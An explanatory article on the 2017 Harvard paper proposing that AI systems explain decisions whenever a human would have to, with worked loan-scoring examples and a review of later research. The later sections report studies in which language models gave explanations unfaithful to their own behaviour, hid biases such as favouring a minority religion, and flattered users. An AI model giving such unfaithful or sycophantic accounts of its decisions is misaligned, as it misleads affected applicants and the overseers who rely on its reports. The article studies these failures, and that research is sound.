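# "Accountability of AI Under the Law": explanation as a legal requirement for AI

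## What did the 2017 Harvard paper argue?

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) is a working paper on whether the law should require artificial intelligence (AI) systems to give reasons for their decisions. It argued that the law could and should hold AI systems to roughly the same standard of explanation as humans, at least for the present. Finale Doshi-Velez, a Harvard computer scientist, and Mason Kortz, a lawyer at Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic, led the work. Eight colleagues from law, computer science and cognitive science joined them in a working group at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society.

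"Accountability of AI Under the Law" argued that an AI system should have to explain a decision when a human would have to explain the same decision, and not otherwise. Suppose a bank turns down a woman's loan application after a computer system scores it. If a loan officer had made the decision, and she had sued with some evidence that the officer acted on her race, the bank would have had to give an innocent explanation or lose. The paper held that the bank should face the same requirement when a computer system does the scoring.

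### Black boxes and the European dispute

The proposal is more demanding than it sounds because of how engineers build such systems. In older software, a programmer writes the rules, such as refusing a loan to anyone whose income is below a set figure, and anyone who reads the code can find the rule behind a refusal. In a machine-learning system, an algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers until the system's outputs fit the record of past loans. An engineer can read every one of those numbers and still not know why the system refused a particular applicant. Such a system is therefore called a "black box", a term that *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) explains by the same contrast with rule-based software.

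By 2017, lawyers were already arguing over whether Europe had given people a right to explanations from AI systems. In 2016 the European Union (EU) had adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a law on the use of personal data that was to take effect in 2018. Goodman and Flaxman (2016) wrote in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* that the law would "effectively create" such a right, letting people ask why an algorithm had made a decision about them.

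In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) denied that there is such a right and distinguished two kinds of explanation. The first covers how a system works in general, such as what data a credit-scoring system considers, what the score is for, and how lenders will use it. The second covers a specific decision, such as one applicant's score, the data that went into it, and the weight of each item. A company can describe the general workings at any time, but it can explain a specific decision only after making it.

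Wachter and colleagues argued that the binding articles of the GDPR secure only the general kind of explanation. Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, which they called a "right to be informed". Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. It gives the person affected a right to have a human intervene, to express a view and to contest the decision. Only Recital 71, part of the non-binding preamble, mentions an explanation of the decision reached. An earlier draft had contained a right to such an explanation, and Wachter and colleagues took its absence from the final articles to be deliberate.

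Others thought this denial went too far. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, granted that no single provision is called a right to explanation, but they denied that the right was "illusory" and pointed to Articles 13 to 15. Edwards and Veale, in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), were closer to the doubters and called the provisions a "strange mishmash" that countries might interpret differently. Goodman and Flaxman had meanwhile softened their own claim, writing in the journal version of their paper that the law "may" create the right, where they had first written "will". The doubters had the stronger argument on the wording of Article 22. The meaning of "meaningful information" remained unclear, and the question took years to reach the EU's highest court.

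Doshi-Velez and colleagues accepted the narrow reading of the GDPR, writing that the final version "only requires explanation in very limited contexts". Their argument therefore concerns what the law should require of machines, using what US law requires of people as a model, and does not rest on European law.

### What counts as an explanation

"Accountability of AI Under the Law" followed Wachter and colleagues in defining an explanation as a human-interpretable description of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. This excludes the everyday sense of explaining a process in general, as one explains gravity or a cake recipe. Under this definition, an explanation does not require transparency, meaning disclosure of how a system works in general, such as its code or algorithm. A court that wants a loan officer's reasons does not need the signals passing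 through the officer's neurons and could not interpret them anyway. The flow of bits through the bank's computer is just as little use to a refused applicant, who wants to know what in her application led to the refusal.

If explanation required transparency, every demand for reasons would also be a demand for the bank's trade secrets, and a system too complicated for anyone to read could never meet it. Separating the two reduces both problems, provided that someone can get the reasons from outside the system, which is a technical matter. The separation is not quite complete, because in the first version of the paper Doshi-Velez and colleagues allowed that policymakers might demand some transparency as evidence of which queries someone had run on the system to produce the explanation.

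An explanation also has to have the right content. It should let an observer judge how far a particular input determined or influenced the result, and for this the group required an answer to at least one of these questions:

- What were the main factors in the decision? The bank might answer that payment history counted most and income second. The group's own examples are a custody ruling, where one wants to see that the child's interests counted, and a criminal prosecution, where race should not have.
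- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision? The applicant may ask whether she would have got the loan with a higher income, or if she were of another race. The question is most useful where a piece of information has both proper and improper uses. The group cited race in college admissions, which US law still permitted in limited ways in 2017.
- Why did two similar-looking cases come out differently, or two different-looking cases the same? A bank may properly treat income as decisive. It becomes harder to trust if income sinks this application and hardly matters in the next one, from someone in much the same position.

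Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. If the bank lists income and payment history as the main factors, the applicant still does not know whether a raise would have got her the loan. The definition requires only one answer, and the group did not settle who chooses the question, so a bank could pick the one whose answer reveals least.

### When someone may demand one

Explanations take time and effort, so people aren't expected to explain every decision. A doctor who explained each diagnosis to another doctor might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients, so the medical profession asks new graduates to explain their decisions to senior colleagues and mostly doesn't require this of experienced doctors. Doshi-Velez and colleagues identified three conditions that distinguish the cases in which society does think an explanation is due.

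The decision must affect someone other than the person who made it. An investor may well owe a client an explanation for losing the client's money, but she owes nobody an explanation for losing her own. Knowing whether the decision was mistaken must also be useful, usually because somebody can obtain compensation or do better next time. A casino cannot ask a winning roulette player to justify the bet, because it has no recourse against the player and the situation will not recur. The refused loan meets both conditions because it affects the applicant, who can sue, or correct the record and apply again, if she learns that the refusal rested on a mistake.

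Finally, there must be some reason to suspect an error. The reason can come from the inputs, as when the bank never checked her credit report, or had access to her race or to a proxy for it, meaning permitted information that stands in for the forbidden kind. It can also come from the outcome, as when the bank lends to an apparently identical applicant. Sometimes the decision-maker's position is reason enough. Corporate directors can enrich themselves at the shareholders' expense, so society may want them to explain even decisions that look proper. All three conditions are matters of degree. A grave injury that a court could plainly redress lowers the amount of suspicion needed, and strong suspicion can justify demanding an explanation for a fairly minor harm.

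The group then argued that US law already embodies these conditions. The requirements that a decision affect another person and that there be value in knowing if it was wrong correspond to standing, the doctrine that determines who may bring a case in federal court. To have standing, a plaintiff must have suffered an injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Reason to suspect an error corresponds to the burden of production, a party's duty to present enough evidence on a point before the other side has to answer it. In many civil cases, the plaintiff presents evidence of a wrongful decision, and the defendant then has to produce an innocent explanation or concede.

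This is fair as a sketch, but standing only roughly fits. It determines who may sue, and a plaintiff who has it may still never hear the defendant's reasons. The test is also more recent and more contested than a reader of the paper would guess. *The Evolution of Standing and the Need for Foundational Realism* (2025), a note in the Washington University Law Review, traces the test's history and finds no firm constitutional basis for its modern three-part form.

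The paper's loose treatment of the burden of production matters more in practice. Doshi-Velez and colleagues wrote as though a party met the burden by alleging a mistake. In US procedure, a plausible allegation opens the case and usually lets the plaintiff demand documents, but the burden of production comes later and requires evidence. The refused applicant can allege bias as soon as she has some ground for it, but most of the proof will be in the bank's files and software. Whether she gets an explanation could depend on how much she must show before the bank has to answer.

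### How uneven the human duty is

Beyond this outline, the duty to explain varies greatly, and the group chose examples to show this. Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for an injury whether or not it did anything wrong, so its reasons are irrelevant. Someone injured by a badly designed product can recover damages without the court considering how the manufacturer chose the design. Before 1969, a spouse in the United States had to prove a wrong such as adultery or desertion to get a divorce, but now every state grants divorces without requiring a specific explanation.

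In most discrimination cases, the plaintiff has to present some evidence of intentional bias before the defendant must offer a competing account. In certain settings, including jury selection, employment and housing, statistics showing that decisions disproportionately exclude one race or gender can be enough to require an explanation from the decision-maker. The group attributed the difference partly to how severe and common some kinds of discrimination are, and partly to moral repugnance at them.

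The law is no more consistent about when government agencies, judges and juries must explain their decisions. An agency must publicly explain a new policy, but when it later applies that policy to one person, a court will normally presume that it decided correctly, and the agency need only show that it did not act arbitrarily. Some national security decisions may need no explanation. A judge can rule on a request for a hearing with almost no explanation, but must give reasons for a criminal sentence so that the defendant can detect and challenge errors. Nobody can compel a jury to explain why it believed a witness, even though the verdict may matter to the defendant as much as the sentence does. The usual defences of this rule are that jurors who had to explain themselves might prefer popular verdicts to legally correct ones, and that challenges to their reasoning would slow the courts and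 weaken public confidence in trials.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues concluded that the law is inconsistent about when it requires an explanation but fairly consistent about what an explanation must contain. The argument depends on the second claim, because engineers can design systems to give a known form of explanation even if they cannot predict when a court will want one. That claim is also less well supported. The legal examples document the variation in when explanations are required, but the group supported the common form only with illustrations, such as custody and lending, and did not survey cases. One of its own examples fits the form badly. An agency that explains a new policy is justifying a general rule, which does not meet the group's definition of explaining a decision. The form fits a refused loan well because the dispute is over which facts about the applicant counted.

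### The recommendation

Doshi-Velez and colleagues proposed that an AI system should be capable of explaining a decision in any situation where the law would require a human to do so. This "human standard" keeps the law's unevenness about when explanations are required. They gave two reasons for the standard.

The first is that a laxer rule would give AI a "free pass". People and companies that now have to answer for their decisions could avoid doing so by blaming a machine. Faced with evidence of discrimination, the bank could reply that the system had scored the application and that nobody knew why, even though its own loan officer would have to explain the same decision.

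The other reason is the cost of explanation, which takes engineering time and computing power and burdens small companies most. A blanket duty to explain might also push firms towards systems that are easy to explain but work less well. The group's example is a toaster manufacturer, which might drop its smart toasting feature altogether, with no benefit to anyone, if the law required the toaster to explain why the bread was ready. Explanation is more worthwhile for loans, where society may accept a system that costs more and predicts slightly less well in return for being able to verify that it does not discriminate.

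Holding AI to the same standard of explanation as humans still places an extra burden on the bank. A loan officer can usually give her reasons when asked, but engineers have to plan for explanation in advance, as Kortz stressed in the Berkman Klein Center's announcement, *Designing Artificial Intelligence to Explain Itself*. Kortz and Doshi-Velez repeated the point in the Washington Post in March 2018, writing that an AI cannot necessarily explain itself to an outsider "unless we build in the capacity to do so" (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *AI is more powerful than ever. How do we hold it accountable?*, 2018). The bank therefore has to pay for that capacity before it knows whether anyone will sue. The group admitted that it had little data on the costs, and it proposed the human standard as a provisional rule that lawmakers should revisit as the technology changed.

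Doshi-Velez and colleagues posted the first version of the paper on 3 November 2017 and a revision on 21 November. They make the same argument in both, and in both abstracts they call the kind of explanation the law requires "generally" feasible in technical terms. In the abstract on the Berkman Klein Center's publication page, they wrote the more cautious "often". They took the paper to the Privacy Law Scholars Conference in 2018. A third version, from 20 December 2019, is a rewritten working draft with two more authors, and its abstract no longer includes the recommendation. The 2017 text is therefore the one to cite for the human standard.

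## Can a machine give the explanation the law asks for?

Doshi-Velez and colleagues concluded that a machine can, for the most part, give the explanation the law asks for. Applying the human standard to AI would achieve little if nobody could get reasons out of a black box, so they described how an engineer could get them without reading the system's internals. The engineer runs a past case again with one fact altered and sees whether the decision changes, a test that works better on computers than on people.

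### Explaining one refusal

Suppose a lender's system gives each applicant a score and approves those who reach 50:

score = income in thousands of dollars + 5 × years of credit history − 15 × missed payments

A real system would be far more complicated, and an outsider would see only its inputs and outputs. Applicant A earns $38,000, has four years of credit history and has missed one payment. She scores 43, so the lender refuses her. To find out why, an engineer changes one input at a time. Another $5,000 of income would raise her score to 48, and so would another year of credit history, but neither alone is enough. Without the missed payment she would score 58 and get the loan, so the missed payment is the main factor.

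Applicant B earns $20,000, has five years of credit history and has never missed a payment. She scores 45, and the lender refuses her too, but for different reasons. Another $5,000 of income or another year of history would have got her the loan. A local explanation is an account of which factors mattered in one decision. It may differ from case to case, as it does here, even though the lender applies the same formula to everyone.

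A list of factors is not enough for the law's purposes. An applicant who is told she was denied a loan because of a missed payment will expect approval once her record is clean. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore also required counterfactual faithfulness, meaning that when a factor in the explanation changes, the system's decision must change as the explanation implies, at least for similar cases. For example, an explanation of how a doctor treated a frail, elderly patient should hold for an elderly patient who is slightly less frail, but it need not hold for a young cancer patient.

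### Measuring faithfulness

"Accountability of AI Under the Law" formalizes this by separating the AI system from the explanation system, a tool that probes the AI system from outside. The AI system takes the applicant's data, x, and predicts an outcome, ŷ. The explanation system produces a readable rule, e_x, for this one applicant, and applying that rule to x gives a second prediction, ỹ. The explanation is locally faithful if ỹ and ŷ agree on x and on inputs that differ slightly from x.

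For Applicant A, the readable rule might be "approved if and only if no payment was missed". To test it, the engineer takes incomes of $33,000, $38,000 and $43,000, histories of three, four and five years, and either no missed payment or one. That makes 18 cases, with these scores:

| Missed payments | Credit history | Income 33 | Income 38 | Income 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 years | **48** | 53 | 58 |
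| 0 | 4 years | 53 | 58 | 63 |
| 0 | 5 years | 58 | 63 | 68 |
| 1 | 3 years | 33 | 38 | 43 |
| 1 | 4 years | 38 | 43 (Applicant A) | 48 |
| 1 | 5 years | 43 | 48 | **53** |

The readable rule matches the lender's decision in 16 of the 18 cases, or 89%. In the two exceptions, shown in bold, the lender refuses an applicant with a clean record, an income of $33,000 and three years of history, and approves one with a missed payment, an income of $43,000 and five years of history.

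If the dispute is about race, an examiner can resubmit the loan application with only the race changed. A different decision shows that race played a part, and the law requires no further explanation. The company is responsible for finding out whether the fault lay in the data or the algorithm. Because the examiner can run this test by submitting cases and collecting decisions, without seeing the lender's formula, Doshi-Velez and colleagues thought explanation would leave trade secrets largely intact.

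A regulator could also use the test to set a standard. "Accountability of AI Under the Law" suggests that the law could require faithful explanations in a certain share of cases, or in certain kinds of case, and let the system use more complex logic in the few that need it.

However, a required rate means little until someone decides which cases count as similar. If the engineer adds incomes of $28,000 and $48,000 to the test, the same explanation matches the lender's decisions in only 24 of 30 cases, or 80%. It would then fail an 85% requirement that it would meet on the narrower set.

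The choice of test also affects which explanation counts as more faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares accepted measures. One removes the factors that an explanation picks out and checks how far the system's score falls. Another keeps only those factors and checks whether the score stays about the same. The paper proves that these two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and that each can also conflict with a third, which checks how well the weights assigned to the factors predict changes in the score. It argues that no measure is correct for every purpose, and that whoever requires faithfulness has to say what the explanation is for.

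They applied this to the adverse action notice, the statement of specific reasons that a US lender must give an applicant it turns down. Researchers at Wells Fargo had proposed choosing the reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile and dividing the gap in score among the factors. In the example of the invented lender, the choice of profile can change which reason comes first. Compared with someone who has an income of $45,000, six years of history and no missed payments, A loses 7 points on income, 10 on history and 15 on the missed payment, so the missed payment is the first reason. Compared with someone who has an income of $60,000 and five years of history, she loses 22 points on income, which becomes the first reason.

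### Proxies

Changing one input also fails to catch discrimination that works through other inputs. The invented lender's formula does not include gender, so changing an applicant's gender does not affect the score. But suppose women in this market have credit histories one year shorter than men with the same income and payment record, and so score 5 points lower. A man with an income of $33,000, four years of history and no missed payments scores 53 and gets the loan, while a woman with the same income and payment record but three years of history scores 48 and does not.

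Credit history is then acting as a proxy for gender. The woman could receive a faithful explanation, that one more year of credit history would have got her the loan, without learning about this pattern. To find it, someone has to compare men with women across many applications, which is impossible unless the applicants' gender was recorded.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues recognised that leaving out a forbidden input gives little protection, because AI systems can easily reconstruct age, gender or social class from data such as shopping habits. They concluded that the law must let designers collect the protected information but restrict its use to checking the system. They also accepted that some discrimination shows up only in aggregate statistics. Even a faithful explanation of one decision would not reveal it.

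### What the group conceded

The loan example is easy because its inputs already mean something to the applicant. A self-driving car takes in streams of sensor readings, and a diagnostic system may use tens of thousands of variables where a doctor would use terms like sepsis or hypertension. Engineers can train a system to translate raw inputs into such terms, but they need many examples of raw data with the right labels. Even then, some tests are hard to construct. For example, checking whether a face-recognition system discriminates by gender would require two faces that differ only in gender.

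Translation works best when everyone knows the relevant terms in advance, but in litigation they often emerge only after the case has begun. A human witness can answer a new question, but an AI system may need new training data first. If a lender has never recorded its applicants' ages, nobody can establish which inputs served as proxies for age. "Accountability of AI Under the Law" notes that courts already deal with missing information, for instance by drawing conclusions against the party that could have supplied it. The two sides might also agree on a substitute measure.

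Planning ahead also means keeping records. An engineer can rerun Applicant A's case only if the lender can still run the system used to decide it and has not deleted her data to save storage or protect privacy. The claim that legal explanation is "generally" feasible therefore applies to systems whose designers chose the terms, gathered the examples and stored the decisions beforehand.

### The choices behind a true explanation

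Even a well-prepared lender must choose what to tell the applicant. Applicant A would have got the loan with any one of three changes: no missed payment, an income of $45,000, or six years of credit history. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) examines what determines which of these the lender tells her.

Methods for finding counterfactuals usually look for the smallest change that reverses the decision. To decide whether $7,000 more income is a smaller change than two more years in a job, the lender needs a common scale, which it normally bases on the spread of its own data. Two lenders with different data could therefore give the same applicant different explanations, and neither scale would reflect how hard each change would be for her.

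Barocas and colleagues found further assumptions in the step from an explanation to something a person can do:

- Changing one factor may change another. A better-paid job raises income but resets the length of employment, which a lender may also count.
- Advice that helps with the loan may be bad advice overall, as when someone needs to change jobs for the health insurance.
- Lenders retrain their models, so the advice may expire before anyone has managed to follow it.
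- More of a good thing may not help. A model could favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five.
- Lenders set interest rates as well as approving or refusing. Learning how to qualify for an expensive loan may not help someone who wants a cheap one.

These choices give the lender power, which Barocas and colleagues warned it could use for its own profit, for instance by explaining how to reach the interest rate that earns the lender the most. Requiring faithful explanations would not prevent this, because every explanation the lender could choose may be faithful.

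Giving applicants more explanations would help, but it would also weaken the protection for trade secrets. Suppose the invented lender states the minimum income it would accept from three people: $45,000 with four years of history and one missed payment, $40,000 with five years and one missed payment, and $30,000 with four years and none. Anyone who guesses that the formula is a simple sum can work out that each extra year of history lowers the minimum by $5,000 and each missed payment raises it by $15,000. The same conflict exists with a complicated model, though reconstructing it would take many more answers.

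Post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the decision, can also be deliberately set up to mislead. For less deliberate failures, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposed requiring the provider of an explanation to attach a card stating how far it holds. The sample card, based on old German data, is for an applicant whom a system has refused for lack of savings and who could succeed by saving 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that the advice holds only if she does not open a current account, that her housing makes no difference, and that a change in her job or number of dependants might alter the result. A card for Applicant A could say that a clean record would get her the loan as long as her income stayed at $30,000 or more and her history did not get shorter.

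Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual stable if the decision stays favourable throughout some region around the suggested change, or if the same change would also work for similar applicants. They proved that a counterfactual with neither property gives no reliable information about how the system behaves. Doshi-Velez and colleagues had expected trained systems to have fairly simple boundaries between approval and refusal. Günther and colleagues gave a contrary example, a random forest (a common method for data of this kind) in which working more hours than the explanation recommended turned an approval back into a refusal.

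The cards address the concerns Barocas and colleagues raised about side effects and overshooting the target. However, a lender can still retrain its model, and the cards disclose more of the model. Günther and colleagues also leave it to future studies to test whether applicants would understand the cards.

### Language models that give their own reasons

In 2017 the group assumed that a separate tool would produce the explanation. A language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to answer in ordinary language, can now make a decision and give its reasons in the same reply. This takes little extra computation and resembles what a loan officer does. Several experiments have tested whether the stated reasons match the model's behaviour.

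In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) gave seven models three prediction tasks, on income, house prices and heart disease. The tasks were small enough for each model to judge every possible combination of facts, so the researchers knew exactly where its decisions changed. They then asked each model to alter a case so that it would have decided differently. The altered cases usually reversed the decision, but they changed far more than necessary. When asked how a house could be worth over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 answered 46% of the time with the largest house the task allowed. When the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models mostly changed too little. On the income task, the share of answers that reversed the decision fell from 97% to 36%. A refused loan applicant given explanations like these would be told either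 that a far higher income would have been enough, or that a small raise would have been enough when it would not.

Larger models may be better at explaining their own decisions. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten open models edit film reviews and pairs of sentences to reverse the models' own classifications. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Asking a model to identify its key reasons first made its edits less faithful to its own behaviour, but brought them closer to the evidence that people had marked as relevant, which could make the explanation more convincing to a reader.

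The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly about health, work and income. Other models acted as observers, predicting a model's answer to the second case with and without its explanation of the first. The measure was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

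(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If observers predict correctly 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the score is 25%, the share of their errors that the explanation removed. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations did carry information about their behaviour. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 let four men die rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle against taking active measures, but it swerved when the genders were reversed.

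A model's own explanations also outperform those of other models by 2 to 4 percentage points. This is not evidence against a separate explanation system, because the other models explained the same answer to a single case and could not test the model on altered versions of it.

Randomness complicates all such tests. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers and explanations when given the same input twice, whereas Doshi-Velez and colleagues had counted reproducibility among the strengths of AI. But randomness accounts for only part of the failures. Mayne, Kang and colleagues estimated that perfect explanations of one model, Gemma 3 27B, could have scored 91% despite its inconsistency. Its actual score was 35%.

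Language models also explain decisions made by other software. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) collected 141,750 explanations that 20 models gave for refusals under fixed rules, including US rules on food aid, student aid and public housing. In one case, a family had too many assets and also owned a suitable home. Either fact alone barred it from public housing, but a model mentioned only the assets. That reason was true, but a family that acted on it would have been refused again. The same could happen at the invented lender. If Applicant B had also missed a payment, she would score 30, and clearing it would only return her to 45.

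When a refusal had several reasons, knowing that an explanation cited a true reason did not help predict whether acting on the explanation could work. The strongest commercial models gave explanations that could work in 92% to 99% of these refusals, and the smaller open models did so in 23% to 70%. With four or more independent reasons, even the commercial models averaged 84%. One strong open model fell from 97% to 58% when it had to explain refusals without seeing the rules.

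The finding most relevant to discrimination comes from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had seven models decide on loans, job candidates and university applicants, and looked for facts that shifted the decisions but seldom appeared among the stated reasons. Across 2,500 invented loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence identified them as members of a minority religion. Where that sentence reversed the decision, the model cited religion only 12% of the time. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive obstacle in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Someone reading either explanation on its own would have had no reason to suspect bias. The researchers found the effect by changing one fact and running the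 case again, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues had recommended.

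## Is the standard set for humans the right one for machines?

Doshi-Velez and colleagues noted that some grounds for requiring an explanation, such as how serious a decision is, apply whether a person or a machine makes it. Others depend on how easily and reliably the decision-maker can explain the decision, which differs between people and machines. For this reason, they expected the law to eventually require more of people in some situations and more of machines in others.

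A person can explain a decision afterwards without preparing to. A doctor who gave no reasons for a diagnosis can still give them if the patient sues. But her account may be inaccurate, and worry about other people's reactions can affect what she decides and what she says. An AI system has to be prepared in advance to explain its decisions, but it can store its inputs and outputs exactly and repeat a decision on request. Social pressure also doesn't affect it.

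The law excuses jurors from explaining their decisions partly because they might fear public pressure. Doshi-Velez and colleagues concluded that AI does not need this protection because it is free of such pressure. Yet they also recommended holding AI to the human standard, under which a system that did a juror's work would owe no explanation.

The description of AI in "Accountability of AI Under the Law" fits a scoring formula better than a language model. The invented lender's formula gives Applicant A a score of 43 every time, whoever asks. A language model is inconsistent, as noted earlier, and can also give way to users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered and agreed with people too readily. If a lender let refused applicants argue with such a model, the persistent ones might get a different decision, or different reasons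 for the same one. The lender could reduce the problem by fixing the model's version and settings and not showing it applicants' protests, but this requires more of the advance planning that Doshi-Velez and colleagues counted as AI's weakness.

### How well people explain themselves

The human side of the comparison is better supported by evidence. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the psychological research for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and judged people's explanations of their own decisions "largely unreliable". In studies of "choice blindness", people misremember what they chose and then give reasons for a choice they never made. People are also wrong about which facial features they use to recognise someone. Other evidence suggests that people often decide first and find the reasons later.

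Having to explain can also make a decision worse. People are poor at detecting lies when asked directly whether someone is lying, but can do better when their judgement is tested indirectly. Experts may find it especially hard to explain their decisions because practice has made their skills automatic. Even when they do explain, they may not be understood. Phillips and colleagues cite research showing that most of the ways forensic scientists explain evidence to juries are misleading or easily misunderstood.

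Much of this research concerns quick judgements, such as recognising a face. A loan officer works from a file, and a court can check her reasons against it. The research therefore gives good grounds to doubt her if she says that race did not influence her, but much weaker grounds if she says that the applicant's income was below the bank's limit.

### The dispute over a double standard

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues used such evidence to argue that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard. They objected mainly to demands to see inside the system. In 2018, for example, a UK House of Lords committee wrote that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, even if this meant delaying some uses.

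Nobody asks this much of people. If Mary says she stayed in on Saturday because she is saving for a house, she has explained herself without describing her neurons. Judges give reasons of the same kind, and Zerilli and colleagues thought that explanations of a machine's decisions should be similar. A borrower who is refused a loan should learn which factors counted and how much, which is close to what Doshi-Velez and colleagues meant by an explanation. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues attribute the higher expectations of machines to a mistaken belief that we understand how other people decide (reported by Young, 2022, for the British Psychological Society).

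Zerilli and colleagues also considered the objection that one algorithm can affect millions of people. They replied that a supreme court's rulings can also affect millions, and that higher stakes justify stricter scrutiny of any decision-maker, human or not. But they allowed for a stricter standard for machines if machines became much more accurate and less biased than people.

Philosophers who defend a double standard reply that we accept Mary's explanation partly because we cannot get a deeper one. Nobody can inspect her brain in enough detail or redesign it, whereas engineers can inspect and change software, and its designers are responsible for how it works. Suppose the invented lender's software reads a missing income figure as zero. "Your income was too low" would be a faithful explanation of the refusal but would not reveal the fault. Doshi-Velez and colleagues would leave the company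 to find the cause. That approach may be enough to compensate one applicant, but a regulator who wants to prevent more wrongful refusals needs to know about the fault in the software.

Zerilli and colleagues would find this objection hard to reject, because they agree that decisions should be as open as is reasonably practical. If a deeper explanation is easy to get from a machine but impossible to get from a person, their principle supports asking the machine for more.

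Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people are opaque but argues that their opacity is stable and familiar. Human minds evolved slowly and resemble one another, so we know roughly which prejudices to expect. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data, and may discriminate in ways nobody has thought to look for. The earlier example of a language model with a hidden bias in favour of loan applicants from a minority religion supports Hill's point, because an examiner looking for the usual human prejudice would have expected a bias against them.

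However, machines are easier to test for unfamiliar biases. An examiner can put thousands of altered applications through one system, but cannot do this with a loan officer, who would get tired and notice the pattern. Hill's argument therefore supports testing machines more widely than people, and only indirectly supports requiring more explanations from them.

Another objection is that comparing one machine with one mind ignores the institutions that check human decisions. A loan officer follows written policies and answers to managers, and colleagues, appeal courts and the public can scrutinize a judge's reasons. Zerilli and colleagues replied that these checks are weaker than they look. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable, and prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors in similar ways.

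*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2023) gives a different reason to think human decisions are easier to understand than those of machines. Even if a person cannot say why she made a decision, others can often work it out from the norms and habits of the people around her. According to the paper, there is no obvious reason to prefer the decision-maker's own explanation to one that others find. Accepting explanations found by others favors human decision-makers, because we know their surroundings well. It also supports the approach of Doshi-Velez and colleagues, in which an outside examiner finds the explanation by testing the system.

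*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) reviews 34 publications from a six-year period and finds no consensus on whether explanation is necessary for medical AI, and no trend towards one. Those who think it unnecessary often point out that doctors already use treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands.

Zerilli and colleagues make a good case against requiring a view of a system's inner workings before anyone may use it, but they do not show that a machine's explanations need only be as good as a person's. Courts put up with unreliable human explanations because they cannot rerun a person's decision, as they can with a well-kept AI system.

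### What legal reasons are for

The dispute so far has rested on the assumption that a legal explanation reports what caused a decision. In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) argued that the law requires reasons for wider purposes, most of which depend on the decision-maker being human. They identified four purposes and asked whether explanations to the people affected by AI decisions could serve them.

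Having to give reasons can improve an official's decisions. She slows down, thinks about what colleagues or a court will say, and avoids decisions she could not defend. An algorithm does none of this. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accepted that a duty to explain might influence the people who design and deploy the system, but thought the effect was probably small. They gave no evidence of its size, and it could be considerable, because a bank that expects to explain its refusals has a reason to remove a factor it would be embarrassed to name.

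Reasons support due process by helping people challenge a decision. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues objected that common explanation methods produce charts that most people cannot read and that give even an expert only a clue to the cause. They added that a lender and a refused applicant want different things, so the lender has a motive to give a vague or misleading account. Readability is the easier problem to solve, since a lender can write "you missed a payment" instead of sending a chart, but clearer writing does not remove the conflict of interest.

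**Human agency.** Giving reasons treats the person affected as entitled to them and expresses the decision-maker's own responsibility. A machine has no such responsibility to express. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues asked whether its explanation can still show respect for the person affected but left the question open, so their case is weaker on this point than their overall verdict suggests.

**Authority.** People accept decisions more readily when they come with reasons. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues thought that AI explanations would be very good at winning this acceptance, and considered that dangerous. They cited findings that GPT-4 could give coherent explanations for wrong answers, and that people comply more readily with a computer's request when it includes a justification, even an empty one. A rejected applicant might drop a good complaint because the explanation sounded reasonable.

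People accept empty explanations from each other just as easily. In a 1978 experiment that Zerilli and colleagues describe, people were more willing to let someone push into a queue for a photocopier if the person added "because I have to make copies", which gave no real reason. Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, argue that the law already guards against reasons that are persuasive but false. People tend to invent flattering explanations for what they do, and Slosser and Olsen see this as a major reason the law made official decisions reviewable. The same safeguards could apply when a machine supplies the reasons.

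Slosser and Olsen argued that a legal decision is justified if the institution's stated reasons support it under the law, whatever the official's private motives. They were answering other critics, Sarid and Ben-Zvi, who had argued that an AI system cannot justify a legal decision because it has no motives. Slosser and Olsen therefore favour judging a machine's reasons by something like a Turing test, which the machine passes if its reasons are as good as a person's.

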